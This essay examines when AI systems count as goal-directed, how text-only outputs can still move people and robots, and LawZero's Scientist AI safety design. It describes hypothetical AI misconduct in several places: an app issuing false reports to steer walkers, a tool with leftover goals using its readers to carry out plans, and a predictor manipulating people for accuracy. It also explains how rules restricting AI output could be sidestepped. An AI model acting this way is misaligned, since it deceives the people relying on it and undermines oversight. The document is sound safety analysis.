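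This last property protects a classifier from being wrongly credited with a goal only if nobody acts on its labels. Suppose that half of all scenes contain a car, the app always reports correctly whether there is one, and walkers always obey it. The app then scores the full 0.69 for the goal that walkers stop when a car is coming and walk on otherwise. A model trained only on recorded captions would get this score just by being accurate. It would score 0 for the goal that walkers stop regardless of traffic, so the measure rules out some goals.

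If a fault in the earphones swapped the two messages, walkers would step in front of cars and wait at empty roads. The score would still be 0.69, because a system that reliably produces the worst result scores as high as one that reliably produces the best. MacDermott and colleagues mention a signed version of the score, which would be −0.69 here. Neither version measures whether the app would switch its messages to make up for the fault, which is Kenton's test.

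The paper acknowledges that scoring a language model on goals about its own text would not be very insightful, since any system with fixed responses gets the maximum score for producing exactly those responses. A low score may only mean that the investigator chose the wrong variables. The paper also suggests that experiments like Kenton's might separate true goals from those that fit only the situations observed so far.

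Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, see a deeper problem, which is that investigators can keep splitting a goal into finer versions. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece, any piece, or just to stop being hungry. They conclude that measures of goal-directedness show how well a formal model fits a system and cannot be objective. The same problem arises for a street app that keeps walkers off the road, since its goal might concern their safety, their position or their silence. But knowing whether its outputs depend on any of these would be enough to tell whether it has a goal about the world.

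The table applies the five accounts to three systems.

| Account | Thermostat | Chess engine | Image classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dennett | The simplest artefact that the stance fits | It wants to win | At most, it wants to label correctly |
| Ngo | Has only its designers' objective | Plans and compares outcomes, but only on the board | Has only its designers' objective |
| Orseau and colleagues | Borderline | Agent | Depends on whether correct labelling is among the possible goals |
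| Kenton and colleagues | Agent only together with its design process | Adapts by itself if it searches using rules it is given, otherwise through retraining | Training adapts to the stored labels but not to effects on the street |
| MacDermott and colleagues | High score for room temperature | High score for winning | High score for its own labels, which means little |

### The classifier with double weight on one class

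LawZero, an AI safety organisation founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, hopes to build a powerful predictor that has no goals. Its account of goals appears in *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, March 2026), which says that a goal-directed agent prefers one outcome in its environment to another, all else being equal. By that standard, a chess engine has a goal because it favours wins over losses, while a classifier trained with the log-likelihood loss, −ln q, has none. Fornasiere and colleagues think the classifier acquires a preference if its designers artificially double the weight on one class.

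The effect of the double weight is easy to calculate. Suppose that 30% of the scenes that look a certain way contain a car, so the true probability is p = 0.30, and the classifier reports q. With the ordinary loss, its average loss is

−p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q)

which is lowest at q = p, so training favours reporting 0.30. Doubling the weight on "car" changes the first term to −2p ln q. Setting the slope to zero gives 2p/q = (1 − p)/(1 − q), and therefore

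q = 2p / (1 + p)

For p = 0.30 this is 0.60/1.30, or about 0.46. A true probability of 0.50 becomes 0.67, and 0.90 becomes 0.95.

The classifier now overstates the chance of a car, and somebody chose the direction of that bias. If walkers hear more warnings, they will stop more often. To that extent, Fornasiere and colleagues are right that the extra weight adds something that the observations did not.

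Yet the formula does not favour a street with cars over one without, or a walker who stops over one who walks on. It penalises one kind of error more heavily. If the output "car" began to control the traffic lights and the engineers retrained the classifier on the same files, it would still output 0.46. The people who chose the weight may well have a preference about the world, such as fewer injuries, but the classifier need not have that preference.

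The same numbers can arise without any special weight. If an engineer includes every photograph of a car twice, 30 cars and 70 empty roads become 60 cars and 70 empty roads, and an ordinary log-likelihood classifier learns to output 60/130, which is again 0.46. Training on photographs from a street with twice the ratio of cars to empty roads would have the same result if the scenes otherwise looked alike, and for that street 0.46 would be the correct probability. It would be strange to say that the classifier has a preference on the first street but not on the second.

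An app also needs a rule for when to warn the walker. Suppose the double-weight version gives a warning when its report is above 0.5, which happens when the true probability is above 1/3. An unweighted classifier with a warning threshold of 1/3 would give the same warnings. The engineers account for the harm of a missed car during training in one app and in a line of code after the model in the other. If the weight is a preference about the world, then so is the threshold, and nearly every practical use of a neutral predictor involves a threshold.

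So the double weight is better described as a penalty on errors. It matters for accuracy, because someone who takes 0.46 as the true figure will be misled, though anyone who knows the weight can recover the true figure from the reported figure q as q/(2 − q).

### The classifier that plays chess

A counterexample to LawZero's distinction starts with a classifier that takes a chess position and a possible move and grades the move's quality. Engineers can train it with log likelihood. A programmer then adds a loop that grades every legal move and plays the best one. The system now plays chess and may play it well, but the only change is that a program uses the grades to choose moves. On LawZero's account, the whole system prefers winning even though the same model inside it has no preferences.

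The better reply to the counterexample is that the model and the loop can form an agent together even if neither is one alone. On that view, the model can remain a classifier while the whole system pursues checkmate, and the counterexample shows only that a claim about a model need not hold for everything built from it. Another reply is that agency depends on how people create a system, not on what they do with its outputs, but this is hard to maintain when the loop is part of what they create.

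Another reply is that the outputs of an agent worth worrying about depend on what people will do with them. If people responded differently, the agent would output something else to get the same result. The model's grades don't depend on how they are used. If the programmer changed the loop to play the worst-graded move, the model would give the same grades and the system would lose. A model with the goal of winning would reverse its grades if it could find out about the change.

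This reply seems right about the model, but it leaves out a difference between chess moves and cars. A good move is one that tends to lead to a win, so calling a move good already ranks it by its consequences, while the label "car" doesn't rank actions at all. If a programmer connects that label to a wheelchair's brakes, the result is something like a thermostat, a system with one fixed response, which here is to stop the wheelchair for cars. "Safe to cross" is closer to the chess case because it assesses an action by its likely consequences. The more a perception system's labels evaluate actions, the less a programmer has to add to get a system that pursues something.

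Where the grades came from also matters. A model that learned them from a strong player's choices may reproduce behaviour that served the player's goal without having that goal. If the grades came from the results of games the system played using its own earlier grades, training would adapt the system's outputs to their effects, and that process would count as an agent under Kenton's test.

### A working definition and the evidence for it

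These cases suggest a definition that applies whether the output is a label, a sentence or a move. A system has a goal about the world to the extent that it favours some states of the world beyond its own output and selects outputs for their expected effect on those states. If those effects changed and the system could learn of the change, its outputs would change too, even if the correct description of the input stayed the same. The goal belongs to a particular system, which can be a model, a model with a loop around it, or a training process that includes the model.

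Under this definition, a false warning on an empty road is weak evidence that the system has a goal about the world. Levine points out that the same behaviour fits many combinations of goals and beliefs about the world. The warning could come from a truthful model that mistakenly detects a car, or from one whose goal is to make the walker stop.

Experiments can narrow this down by changing the effects while keeping the pictures the same. Testers could show an app built on a language model 1,000 photographs of empty roads, telling it half the time that a walker will hear the caption and half the time that the caption will go into an unread file. If it reported a car in 2% of the photographs either way, they could attribute the errors to poor vision. If the rate rose to 15% when a walker was listening, the app would seem to be trying to affect the walker. They would then have to rule out a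 simpler explanation, such as a habit of writing more cautiously for an audience. To help rule this out, they could make "car" the word that sends walkers forward and see whether the app finds another way to stop them, perhaps by reporting a hole in the pavement. Several different false reports with the same effect would be hard to explain without a goal.

Researchers can supplement behavioural evidence by looking inside the model, as Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) did in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They instructed GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model, to move through a grid to a goal square, one step at a time. Rotating or reflecting the grid made no significant difference to its performance, which suggests that it was following the task and not some accidental feature of the layout. When a locked door blocked the way,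 it fetched the key and reached the goal in every trial.

In another version, the experimenters removed the door but left the now useless key. The model still picked it up in 17% of trials, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. The hypothesis that the model wants to reach the goal square therefore predicts most, but not all, of what it did. The researchers also used probes, small models trained to extract information from a network's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map with the model's position and the goal, along with some of its planned moves. The model's actions were broadly consistent with that map.

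The prompt supplied the goal in this experiment, so the result does not show that a language model forms goals of its own. It does show what to look for in a street app. If a probe showed that the model represented the road as empty and the walker as likely to stop, and if altering the second representation changed the caption, that would be much stronger evidence of a goal about the world than any number of false warnings. Failing to find such a representation would be less conclusive. A probe can detect only what its designers thought to look for, and Arghal and colleagues warn that a system with the wrong goals may behave well whenever good behavior serves those goals.

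## What a text-only output limits and what it leaves open

If a street app did have a goal about the world, it could pursue that goal only through its output. How much protection a text-only output gives therefore depends on how much information the output channel can carry, what form the output takes, and who or what acts on it. Engineers can change one of these without changing the others. For example, the same model can send the word "car" to a phone that speaks it to a pedestrian or to a wheelchair that brakes on receiving it.

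### How much a label or a caption can carry

A choice between two possibilities conveys at most one bit of information, a choice among four at most two bits, and a choice among N at most log₂ N bits. A classifier that outputs one of 1,000 labels therefore conveys at most log₂ 1,000 ≈ 10 bits. If a captioning model picks each token from a vocabulary of 50,000, each token conveys at most log₂ 50,000 ≈ 15.6 bits, and a 20-token caption conveys at most 20 × 15.6 = 312 bits.

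Newer models have larger vocabularies, but this raises the limit only slightly, because the limit grows with the logarithm of vocabulary size. *Actions as Language* (Hancock, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a paper on robot control, lists token numbers above 262,000 for Google's model Gemma 3. That vocabulary is about five times as large, but it raises the limit for a 20-token caption only to 360 bits.

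| Output | Most it can convey, in bits |
|---|---|
| An alarm that is on or off | 1 |
| One of WalkVLM-LR's three danger levels | 1.6 |
| One of 1,000 labels | 10 |
| A 20-token caption from a vocabulary of 50,000 | 312 |
| The probabilities of all 1,000 labels, at 16 bits each | 16,000 |
| A 20-token caption every five seconds for an hour | 225,000 |

How much information a perception system can convey depends on its interface as well as its model. A classifier that reports a probability for every label can convey far more than one that reports only the top label. The total also grows over time, and an hour of captions could hold 28 kilobytes, enough for a short computer program.

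Real outputs convey much less than these limits, which they could reach only if every possible output were equally likely. Most strings of 20 tokens are nonsense, and a good captioning model almost never produces them. An alarm that sounds in 5% of video frames conveys an average of 0.05 × log₂(1/0.05) + 0.95 × log₂(1/0.95) ≈ 0.29 bits per frame.

An output's capacity limits how many different outcomes it can select among, but not how large those outcomes are. If a planner has designed a new protein to cure a disease, as in Yudkowsky's example, and the protein has 300 amino acids, each of 20 possible kinds, specifying it takes 300 × log₂ 20, or about 1,300 bits. A system that can only answer yes or no could not deliver the design in one answer, although an operator could piece it together by asking about 1,300 suitable questions. If biologists had already catalogued the protein, a short name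 would be enough, because the reader could look up the rest.

### A one-bit alarm

A school's fire alarm outputs one bit, since it is either silent or ringing. When it rings, a thousand people leave the building, teachers count their classes and a fire engine sets out. The school wrote and practised the evacuation plan beforehand, so the alarm doesn't need to convey it. A false alarm has the same immediate effect as a real one, and a 500-word description of the fire might well have a smaller effect than the bell.

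In October 2025, an AI system that checks security cameras for guns flagged a student's empty crisp packet as a possible firearm at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. Armed police handcuffed and searched him, as Tsui and Sottile reported in *Student handcuffed after Doritos bag mistaken for a gun*. According to The Baltimore Banner, the student said the officers pointed their guns at him. The company behind the system attributed the mistake to the lighting, the colours of the packet and the way he was holding it.

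Reporting whether a picture shows a gun takes one bit. The system covers more than 7,000 cameras, according to Security Sales & Integration's *Doritos Mistaken for Gun by Baltimore, Maryland High School*, so identifying one of them takes about 13 more bits. This short alert was enough to send armed officers because they were already equipped and trained to respond to armed suspects. The system's misclassification of Doritos as a gun explains the whole event, without any goal on its part.

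### How text moves a robot

A string of digits displayed on a screen has no physical effect, but the same string can control a motor if a program converts each number into a distance or an angle and passes the results to a motor controller. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* discusses a proposal to deny AI systems access to equipment such as robotic arms. Whether a model has that access depends on which program reads its output, and an engineer can add a program that controls an arm without changing the model.

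In *RT-2* (2023), Brohan, Brown and colleagues at Google DeepMind built a well-known robot this way. They took models that answered questions about pictures and trained them to also answer what the robot should do to carry out an instruction. The answer is eight whole numbers. One signals whether to stop, three give the change in the gripper's position, three give its rotation, and one sets how far the gripper opens. Positions and angles vary continuously, so the researchers divided the range of each movement number into 256 equal bins and had the model output the bin number. If a range ran from −12.8 to +12.8 centimetres, each bin would cover a millimetre and bin 138 would mean a movement of about one centimetre. A full command conveys at most 7 × 8 + 1 = 57 bits, less than a fifth of what a 20-token caption can carry.

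The robot data came from demonstrations that 13 robots recorded in an office kitchen over 17 months. The researchers mixed these with the web pictures and text that the models had first learned from, and trained the models on both with the usual next-token loss. On familiar tasks, RT-2 did about as well as its predecessor RT-1, which had no such pretraining. With unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and rooms, RT-2 succeeded 62% of the time and RT-1 32%.

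Most of this advantage seems to have come from the web data. A version with 5 billion weights succeeded 44% of the time in unfamiliar conditions, but only 9% when trained from scratch. But pretraining did not give the robot new movements. It could often carry a drink can to a picture of a named celebrity, which the robot data had never shown, but it was poor at wiping with a towel. When asked what could hammer a nail, one version first wrote that rocks might be useful and then wrote the numbers for a movement.

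RT-2 reserved 256 tokens for its bins, and one version did this by overwriting rarely used tokens. Goyal and colleagues dropped this step in VLA-0. They rescaled each movement value to a whole number from 0 to 1,000 and let the model write it in ordinary digits. During training they hid random characters of the correct answer so that the model would have to use the picture instead of just continuing a number it had begun.

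After 32 hours of training on eight graphics processors, VLA-0 succeeded in 94.7% of attempts on LIBERO, a set of 40 simulated tasks. The only model in the comparison that did better had already trained on a large collection of robot data. On four real tasks, with 100 demonstrations for each, VLA-0 beat SmolVLA by 12.5 percentage points, even though SmolVLA had trained on a large amount of data from the same type of robot. Reducing the range of the numbers from 1,000 to 250 removes about two of the ten bits of capacity in each number, but it lowered the success rate in simulation by only 1.5 points.

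The form of the text can matter more than the range of movements it can express. Hancock and colleagues had one AI model, Gemini, describe recorded robot movements in words. They then trained another, Gemma 3, to write a subtask such as "move to the carrot", a rough plan such as "down and slightly forward", and finally a list of distances. They trained only a small set of added weights, to avoid damaging what the model already knew. They also trained an otherwise identical model to write ten of the rarest tokens in its vocabulary in place of the digits. Both models could express the same movements. But when the task was to pick up whatever lay above a picture of the cartoon character Ash Ketchum, who does not appear in the robot data, the model that used ordinary digits succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 30% for the model that used rare tokens.

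*CLAP* (2026) found a larger gap on a real robot arm. A model with 2 billion weights that described each movement in words before giving the numbers succeeded in 60% of attempts, compared with 15% for a matching model that wrote only numbers, as VLA-0 does. In simulation, the numbers-only model reached about 76%, well below the 94.7% in the original VLA-0 experiment, so this kind of model probably needs more careful or longer training.

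### A robot arm without robot training

All of these models learned from recorded robot movements. In October, Yi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed in *VLMs are Native Action Models* that a general model can control a robot arm without such recordings. They used Qwen-3.8-27B, a vision-language model with 27 billion weights. A program drew the gripper's three axes on the picture from a camera on the robot's wrist. In the prompt, the researchers explained the axes and gave the task, the measured distance to the nearest surface ahead and the answer format. The model then wrote a line of ten numbers, using only its ordinary vocabulary.

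In the paper's example, the first number is 0, meaning the task is unfinished. The next four give a direction and a distance of 6 centimetres, or 2.4 centimetres along the first axis, −0.6 along the second and about 5.5 along the third. The gripper then turns by −45 degrees around the third axis, and the final number sets it to open fully. Ordinary geometry code converts the line into joint angles. After the arm has moved, the cameras take new pictures and the program prompts the model for another line.

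The researchers gave the model 30 attempts at each of six tasks, and 79.4% of the attempts succeeded. It closed a laptop every time and grasped a cucumber 93% of the time, but folded a towel in only a third of its attempts. Four models built for robots needed about 30 demonstrations per task to do as well. When the researchers changed the objects and their positions, the untrained model still succeeded 77% of the time, while the best of the robot models fell to 40% even after 50 demonstrations per task.

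Success fell to zero when the prompt lacked the drawn axes or the measured distance, and to 11.7% when the model could not reason in text before answering. On harder tasks, such as hanging a cup on a peg, the model generally failed until the researchers fine-tuned it on 30 demonstrations per task. It then succeeded 67% of the time, compared with 70% for π₀-FAST, a model with extensive robot training. The fine-tuning used the same text format and next-token loss as before.

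Robot engineers usually choose output formats other than text. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey from November, recommends predicting several movements at once. It suggests methods that generate movements as continuous values for fast or dexterous work, and compressed action tokens for developers who want to keep a pure next-token model. Speed is one reason to avoid text. The model that Hancock and colleagues trained typically took 6.1 seconds to plan and write a set of movements. Controlling a robot through text is therefore inconvenient but possible.

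### Whether these models had goals of their own

None of these experiments shows that a model had a goal of moving anything before somebody trained or prompted it to. RT-2 and VLA-0 learned by copying demonstrations, and a model can copy a movement that served a person's goal without having that goal.

The untrained model in the experiment by Yi and colleagues is a harder case, because it closed the drawer without any demonstrations to copy. But its instructions were to close the drawer, and a program repeatedly queried it for the next movement. Given a different instruction, the same model would have reached for a banana. The experiment shows that a general model can work out which movements serve a goal it is given. That ability would be useful to a system with goals of its own, but it is not evidence that the model has any.

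Another result resembles the test that Kenton and colleagues proposed, which changes what a system's outputs do. The researchers replaced the axes on the gripper with axes centred on the robot's base or camera, so the same numbers produced different movements. The model did not adjust its numbers correctly, and its success rate fell to zero. A system with both a firm goal and good spatial skills would have adapted, but this model may just have been bad at geometry, so its failure is weak evidence about whether it had a goal.

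The experiment implies that if a street app is built on such a model, the part that describes a junction could already steer a robot arm with some success, given the right prompt, cameras and control program. That part moves nothing now because no program treats its captions as commands. A narrow vision model like Mobilio's offers more protection because it cannot write the arm's movements.

### The rule about pixels on a screen

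Limiting a system to text may be worthwhile even though text can move machines. In *In defense of oracle ("tool") AI research*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2019) proposed the rule that "AGIs are not allowed to do anything except output pixels onto a screen." He argued that societies will eventually have to agree not to build certain systems, and that such a rule will be easier to keep if outside auditors can check it. An auditor can see whether a computer has a motor or a network connection. Under a rule that allowed low-impact agents, the auditor would have to decide how low was low enough, and developers could dispute every case.

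Byrnes also hoped for a technical barrier to turning a system that only answers questions into an unrestricted agent. If a company instead runs an agent that asks permission before acting, a rogue employee might need only a small change to make it stop asking. Converting the question-answering system should take more work, though he doubted the barrier would be very high and was not sure there would be one at all.

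He assumed that developers had already learned to build oracles that answer honestly and without manipulation, and he saw the rule as only one of several measures. He would have exempted robots with narrow abilities, though he was unsure where to draw that line. In 2022 he added a note saying that the post contained errors and no longer reflected his thinking, but it still states the argument clearly.

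As one commenter pointed out, a computer cannot change only the pixels on its screen. It also changes the voltages in its circuits, the electromagnetic field around the monitor and the brain of whoever reads the text. An auditor can still check whether a system's output goes to a screen or a motor without ruling out every physical side effect.

A more serious difficulty is that the rule doesn't cover what happens to the text after it reaches the screen. Screen readers speak displayed text aloud for blind users, and a programmer could write a similar program that sends the text to a robot. The model would still only be putting pixels on a screen, and the auditor who had inspected its computer would find nothing wrong. To be effective, the rule would also have to cover the programs and cameras that read the screen. Compliance would still be easier to check than whether an agent's impact is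 low, but an auditor would have to inspect more than the model's computer.

The hope for a technical barrier also looks weaker than it did in 2019. Yi and colleagues got a general model to control an arm with suitable cameras, some drawn lines, a prompt and conversion code, but no further training. Picking up a cucumber is far from reshaping the world, which was Byrnes's worry, but the change from writing answers to issuing commands was not the difficult part.

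### What a small range of actions is worth

A system's affordances are the actions it can take in a given deployment. A system with few affordances has fewer ways to do harm, whether by mistake or in pursuit of a bad goal, regardless of its internal workings. A street app that can only speak delays a walker when it falsely announces "car approaching", but if it also controls the traffic lights, the same mistake can stop a line of traffic or send someone into the road.

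Leaving the action to a person also slows it down. VLA-0 sends its robot four commands a second, or 240 a minute, and nobody could read and approve each one. An app that speaks to a walker every five seconds produces 12 sentences a minute, so the walker can compare each one with the sound of an engine or the feel of the kerb under a cane before taking a step.

When a program acts on a model's text, its designers can limit which commands it carries out. Hancock and colleagues used a filter that blocked any command that would have driven the arm into the counter or the wall. A check on format alone is a much weaker limit. Yi and colleagues forced their fine-tuned models to produce only correctly formatted lines, which raised a small model's success rate in simulation from about 73% to 83%. This made the robot more reliable but didn't restrict its movements, since a correctly formatted line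 can still describe a harmful one.

### People who act on the text

A text-only system can take few actions on its own, but it can have large effects through people who do what it says. A person who reads its output can do far more than a robot arm can, such as make a phone call, transfer money, write a program or press a button that the system cannot reach. These people are a safeguard only to the extent that they notice bad advice and refuse to follow it.

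People may not reliably check an AI's advice. A commenter replied to Byrnes with a passage from *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, which argues that people might lack the time, opportunity, motivation, intelligence or confidence to do so, especially once the system has built up a reputation for being right. Officials might also follow the advice to avoid blame if something goes wrong. In some of the cases the passage mentions, people doubted a model's results and even found plausible errors in them, but went along because they could not prove the model wrong.

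The passage also describes military robots that detect snipers and point them out to soldiers. If the soldiers trust such a robot completely, they are in a sense carrying out its orders, and arming the robot would remove only a formality. But a soldier who checks first can hold fire on seeing a child at the window, and would lose that chance if the robot shot by itself.

A human reviewer who catches a mistake helps only if the correction reaches the people who are about to act. At Kenwood High School, the district's security department reviewed and cancelled the alert, as Security Sales & Integration reported, but the principal did not know this and the police became involved.

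A blind pedestrian is in a weaker position than that reviewer because they cannot look at the road, and a car at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 28 metres in the two seconds it takes to speak a short warning. Suppose the app wrongly says "road clear" at 100 out of 100,000 crossings. If pedestrians listen carefully for traffic and catch 60 of these mistakes, 40 people step out in front of a car. If months of good service have led them to stop listening and they catch only 10, 90 people do. The app's accuracy and output are the same in both cases, but its mistakes endanger more than twice as many people when they rely on it more.

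A system can make mistakes like these without having a goal. *Tools versus agents* raises the possibility that developers cannot create a superintelligent tool without giving it goals at some stage, and then fail to remove them all. Such a tool would not need an arm or a network connection, because it would use the people who read its answers to carry out its plans. It would have to persuade them through text, which is harder than sending a command to a motor, and readers who compared its answers might find that its errors all favored the same outcome.

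## The argument that training to predict gives a system no goals

A text-only system would steer its readers on purpose only if it had a goal to steer them towards. One argument for thinking that a predictor won't acquire such a goal has four steps:

1. Each training update depends only on a fixed set of data and on the model's own outputs for that data.
2. What people do after receiving an output therefore never enters the loss.
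3. So training never favours a model because its outputs steer the world.
4. Steering the world reliably takes many choices that fit together, and a model is very unlikely to make them all by chance.

Anyone with access to the training code can check the first two steps by reading it. The fourth step requires an estimate, and Bengio (2025) gave one for the board game Go in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*. If about one move in 100 is good and a game takes about 100 moves, a player who moves at random has a probability of about 0.01¹⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰, of choosing a good move every time.

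But a model can learn to play Go well by predicting the moves of strong players, without any reward for winning, because those moves are already coordinated towards winning. Text also records goal-directed behaviour, because people write to persuade, warn and sell. A language model that learns to continue such writing learns patterns of persuasion, even though no reader's reaction enters its loss. Fornasiere and colleagues accept that a language model often behaves like an agent through imitation, especially when the prompt sets a goal. The third step is therefore true of direct rewards, but it doesn't rule out goal-directed behaviour that a model copies from its data.

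### Estimating what is true instead of what people write

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) give the fullest version of the argument and try to close this gap by changing the data. They describe the Scientist AI, a design built around a model called the Predictor, which takes a statement y and a context x and returns the probability that y is true given x. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the statement is that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, and the answer is 0.05.

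Training moves these answers towards the Bayesian posterior,

Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ)

where Dₙ is a fixed set of n records and P₀ is the prior, the probabilities assigned before seeing any records. The prior covers possible causal models of the world and favours those with short descriptions. Conditioning on the records then raises the weight of the models that made those records probable.

Before training, a program rewrites the data in a step that LawZero calls contextualisation. It states direct measurements, the outputs of executed programs and proven theorems as facts, and turns almost everything else into a record that source S said X. For example, "The Earth is constantly accelerating upward" becomes a record that the Flat Earth Society said this in its list of frequently asked questions in 2025. The record is true even though the claim is false. Whether X is true becomes a separate,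 unobserved variable. A second model, the Explainer, suggests explanations for each record, and must include "X is true" among them whenever somebody has asserted X. The Predictor assigns probabilities to these explanations, and training adjusts the probabilities according to how well the explanations account for the records.

Suppose 30% of street photographs of a certain kind contain a car half hidden behind a van, and annotators miss half of these cars but never report one that isn't there. A model that imitates annotators should mention a car with probability 0.15, although the probability that a car is there is 0.30. Even when an annotator mentions no car, the probability that one is there is 0.15/(0.15 + 0.70), or about 0.18. A model could learn the 0.30 and 0.18 figures from contextualised data if other records, perhaps from roadside sensors, showed how often annotators miss cars.

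Contextualisation is also meant to stop the model from adopting other people's aims. "Stop, there's a car!" is recorded in the data as something a person shouted, and the model has to explain the shout, perhaps by inferring that a car was coming and that the person wanted to protect a friend. It is not rewarded for producing similar shouts. It is uncertain whether this would work. Bengio and colleagues list what the rewriting program must achieve but do not provide the program. They also assume, but have not tested, that facts about the world will explain the records better than facts about who says what.

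### What training may not reward

The second part of the design is consequence invariance, a property of the training process. The loss, the rule for updating weights and the rule for choosing among saved versions of the model must not favour a Predictor because of the effects of deploying it, whether developers observe, predict or merely want those effects. Bengio's talk makes the same point about training that anticipates the model's future errors, since a model could reduce those errors by influencing the engineers who run it.

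The Predictor may still learn about consequences. For example, it may estimate how likely a walker is to step out if the app says "road clear", as long as training does not score that estimate by what a walker does after hearing the app. Bengio and colleagues suggest first computing the model's beliefs about the past, then preventing errors in its predictions about the future from changing those beliefs.

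They also give a formal definition. Take a relabelling σ of possible futures that leaves the past alone and preserves all the prior probabilities. Training is consequence-invariant if it treats a model and its relabelled counterpart alike:

ν(σQₜ | σQₜ₋₁) = ν(Qₜ | Qₜ₋₁)

Here Qₜ is the model after step t and ν is the probability of that update. A training program that rewarded models for bringing about one future would fail this test, because swapping that future with an equally probable one would change which model the program favoured.

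In the paper's example, a counter moves one step left or right at a time along a number line, with odds that depend partly on what the predictor announces. Swapping left and right is a valid relabelling, so if an invariant predictor gives a step to the right a probability of 0.7 when the counter is at 3, it must give that step 0.3 when the counter is at −3. Pushing the counter towards 5 from everywhere would require favouring steps to the right at both 3 and −3, so an invariant predictor cannot do it. But it can push the counter towards 0, because 0 is its own mirror image.

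Bengio and colleagues point out this exception and add that the protection depends on how many such swaps the Predictor's questions can express, which they have not analysed. They require only the training process to be invariant, because a half-trained model will almost certainly make lopsided errors. Even this requirement is strong and hard to check from a system's behaviour. They also leave open exactly how the formal definition relates to the plain ban on rewarding consequences.

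### The guardrail

A predictor with no preferences about outcomes could still help somebody make a poison. To guard against this, ordinary program code uses the Predictor to estimate the probability of a designated harm H if the answer is released and if the system gives no prediction. The code withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of H, ln(p/(1 − p)), by at least a threshold α.

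In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would and a 30% chance that releasing this answer would lead to harm, so the system withholds it. LawZero doesn't give the risk of harm if the system stays silent. If that risk were 1%, releasing the answer would raise the log-odds of harm from −4.60 to −0.85, an increase of 3.75. With α set at 1, the guardrail would block that answer but allow one that raised the risk from 1% to 1.5%, a log-odds increase of 0.41.

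The whole system therefore takes consequences into account, but through a rule that people wrote and can inspect. The guardrail relies on the Predictor's own estimates, so if the Predictor underestimated the harm of particular dangerous answers, the guardrail would let them through.

### A bound on dangerous predictors

The main theorem limits the probability that training produces such a Predictor. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if deploying it behind its guardrail would raise the log-odds of H by more than a chosen amount, compared with a system that never answers. Training involves chance, for example in the starting weights and the order of the data, so the probability refers to all the ways a training run might go. The bound is

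P(dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

Both factors are defined by sorting all possible Predictors into narrow bands of similar loss. R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the weights are random. C_bad is a limit on how many times larger training can make the dangerous fraction of a band. The dangerous fraction of each band after training is therefore at most C_bad × R_shell, and so is any average over the bands.

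Suppose one Predictor in a billion is dangerous in the worst band. If training multiplies that fraction by at most 1,000, the probability of a dangerous result is at most one in a million. If training could multiply it by a billion, the bound would be 1, which is uninformative because every probability is at most 1.

Bengio and colleagues expect R_shell to be tiny because serious harm usually takes many errors that fit together. In their example, a mental-health chatbot's guardrail would have to misjudge 100 critical messages to each of 100 users before the designated harm occurred. If 1% of Predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the fraction making all 10,000 would be 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They call the 1% illustrative, and the theorem does not assume independence.

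A neural network's errors are unlikely to be independent, because the same weights produce all its answers. A network that treated one style of conversation as harmless could make all 10,000 errors for that one reason. If one network in a million had this flaw, R_shell would be at least 10⁻⁶, no matter how many errors the harm required.

An appendix to the paper makes the geometry more precise. Suppose a Predictor can deviate from the posterior in d independent directions, of which m matter for the harm, and that its total deviation is equally likely to point any way. The probability that at least a share v of the (squared) deviation falls in the harmful directions is then at most

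exp(−(d/2) × [v ln(v/r) + (1 − v) ln((1 − v)/(1 − r))]), where r = m/d and v > r

With d = 10,000, m = 100 and v = 0.1, the bound on the dangerous fraction is about 10⁻³¹⁴. Bengio and colleagues expect the logarithm of the enrichment from training to grow roughly with m, not with the far larger d. On these assumptions, even if training multiplied the dangerous fraction by e¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³, the result would still be negligible, at around 10⁻²⁷⁰. But they acknowledge that this advantage can disappear if the harmful errors lie in directions where a model can vary widely with little change in its loss. With the blind spot above, enrichment by a factor of a million would make the bound uninformative.

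### How much rests on the enrichment assumption

Bengio and colleagues say that the theorem follows by algebra if C_bad exists. The theorem requires only that C_bad be finite, and a finite number can be far too large to help. They also say that neither factor can be computed directly in practice. The safety conclusion therefore depends almost entirely on arguments that the product is small.

Training is meant to make abilities that are rare among random networks common. Hardly any random network can describe a street, but nearly every network in the batch can after training. Comparing Predictors with equal loss is meant to remove this effect, but it would require comparing a good captioning model with random networks that happen to describe pictures just as well. Nobody has ever seen such a network, so what engineers know about ordinary random networks is of little use here.

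To predict people accurately, a model may need detailed knowledge of how they respond to what they hear, and possibly some ability to work out plans. If the parts of the network that hold this knowledge or work out plans could easily begin to shape its answers, training might make dangerous Predictors much more common without ever rewarding steering. Consequence invariance removes the most obvious cause of this enrichment, but it gives no estimate of how much other causes would produce. The argument is therefore only as strong as one's confidence that the remaining enrichment is small.

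The paper also gives an argument that doesn't rely on the enrichment assumption. As computation increases, the Predictor approaches the posterior, so if the posterior behind a guardrail is safe, the Predictor is also safe in the limit. This result is weaker because every real training run stops short of the limit.

### Accuracy as a goal

A predictor might acquire accuracy as a goal, and then pursue whatever helps it to be accurate. *Some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist*, a LessWrong post written before the 2026 paper, develops this worry for models trained on fixed data. A general predictor constantly makes small internal choices, such as which inputs to attend to and which calculations to run first, and training shapes these choices to serve accuracy. Once the model understands that its outputs influence people, it would be natural for it to use that influence for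 accuracy too. A street app of this kind might direct walkers to quiet roads because they are easy to describe.

Bengio and colleagues reply that training never rewards this. Training scores the model on records that its outputs cannot change, and developers use only those records to choose among saved versions. The Predictor also keeps no memory between questions that it could use to carry out a long-term plan.

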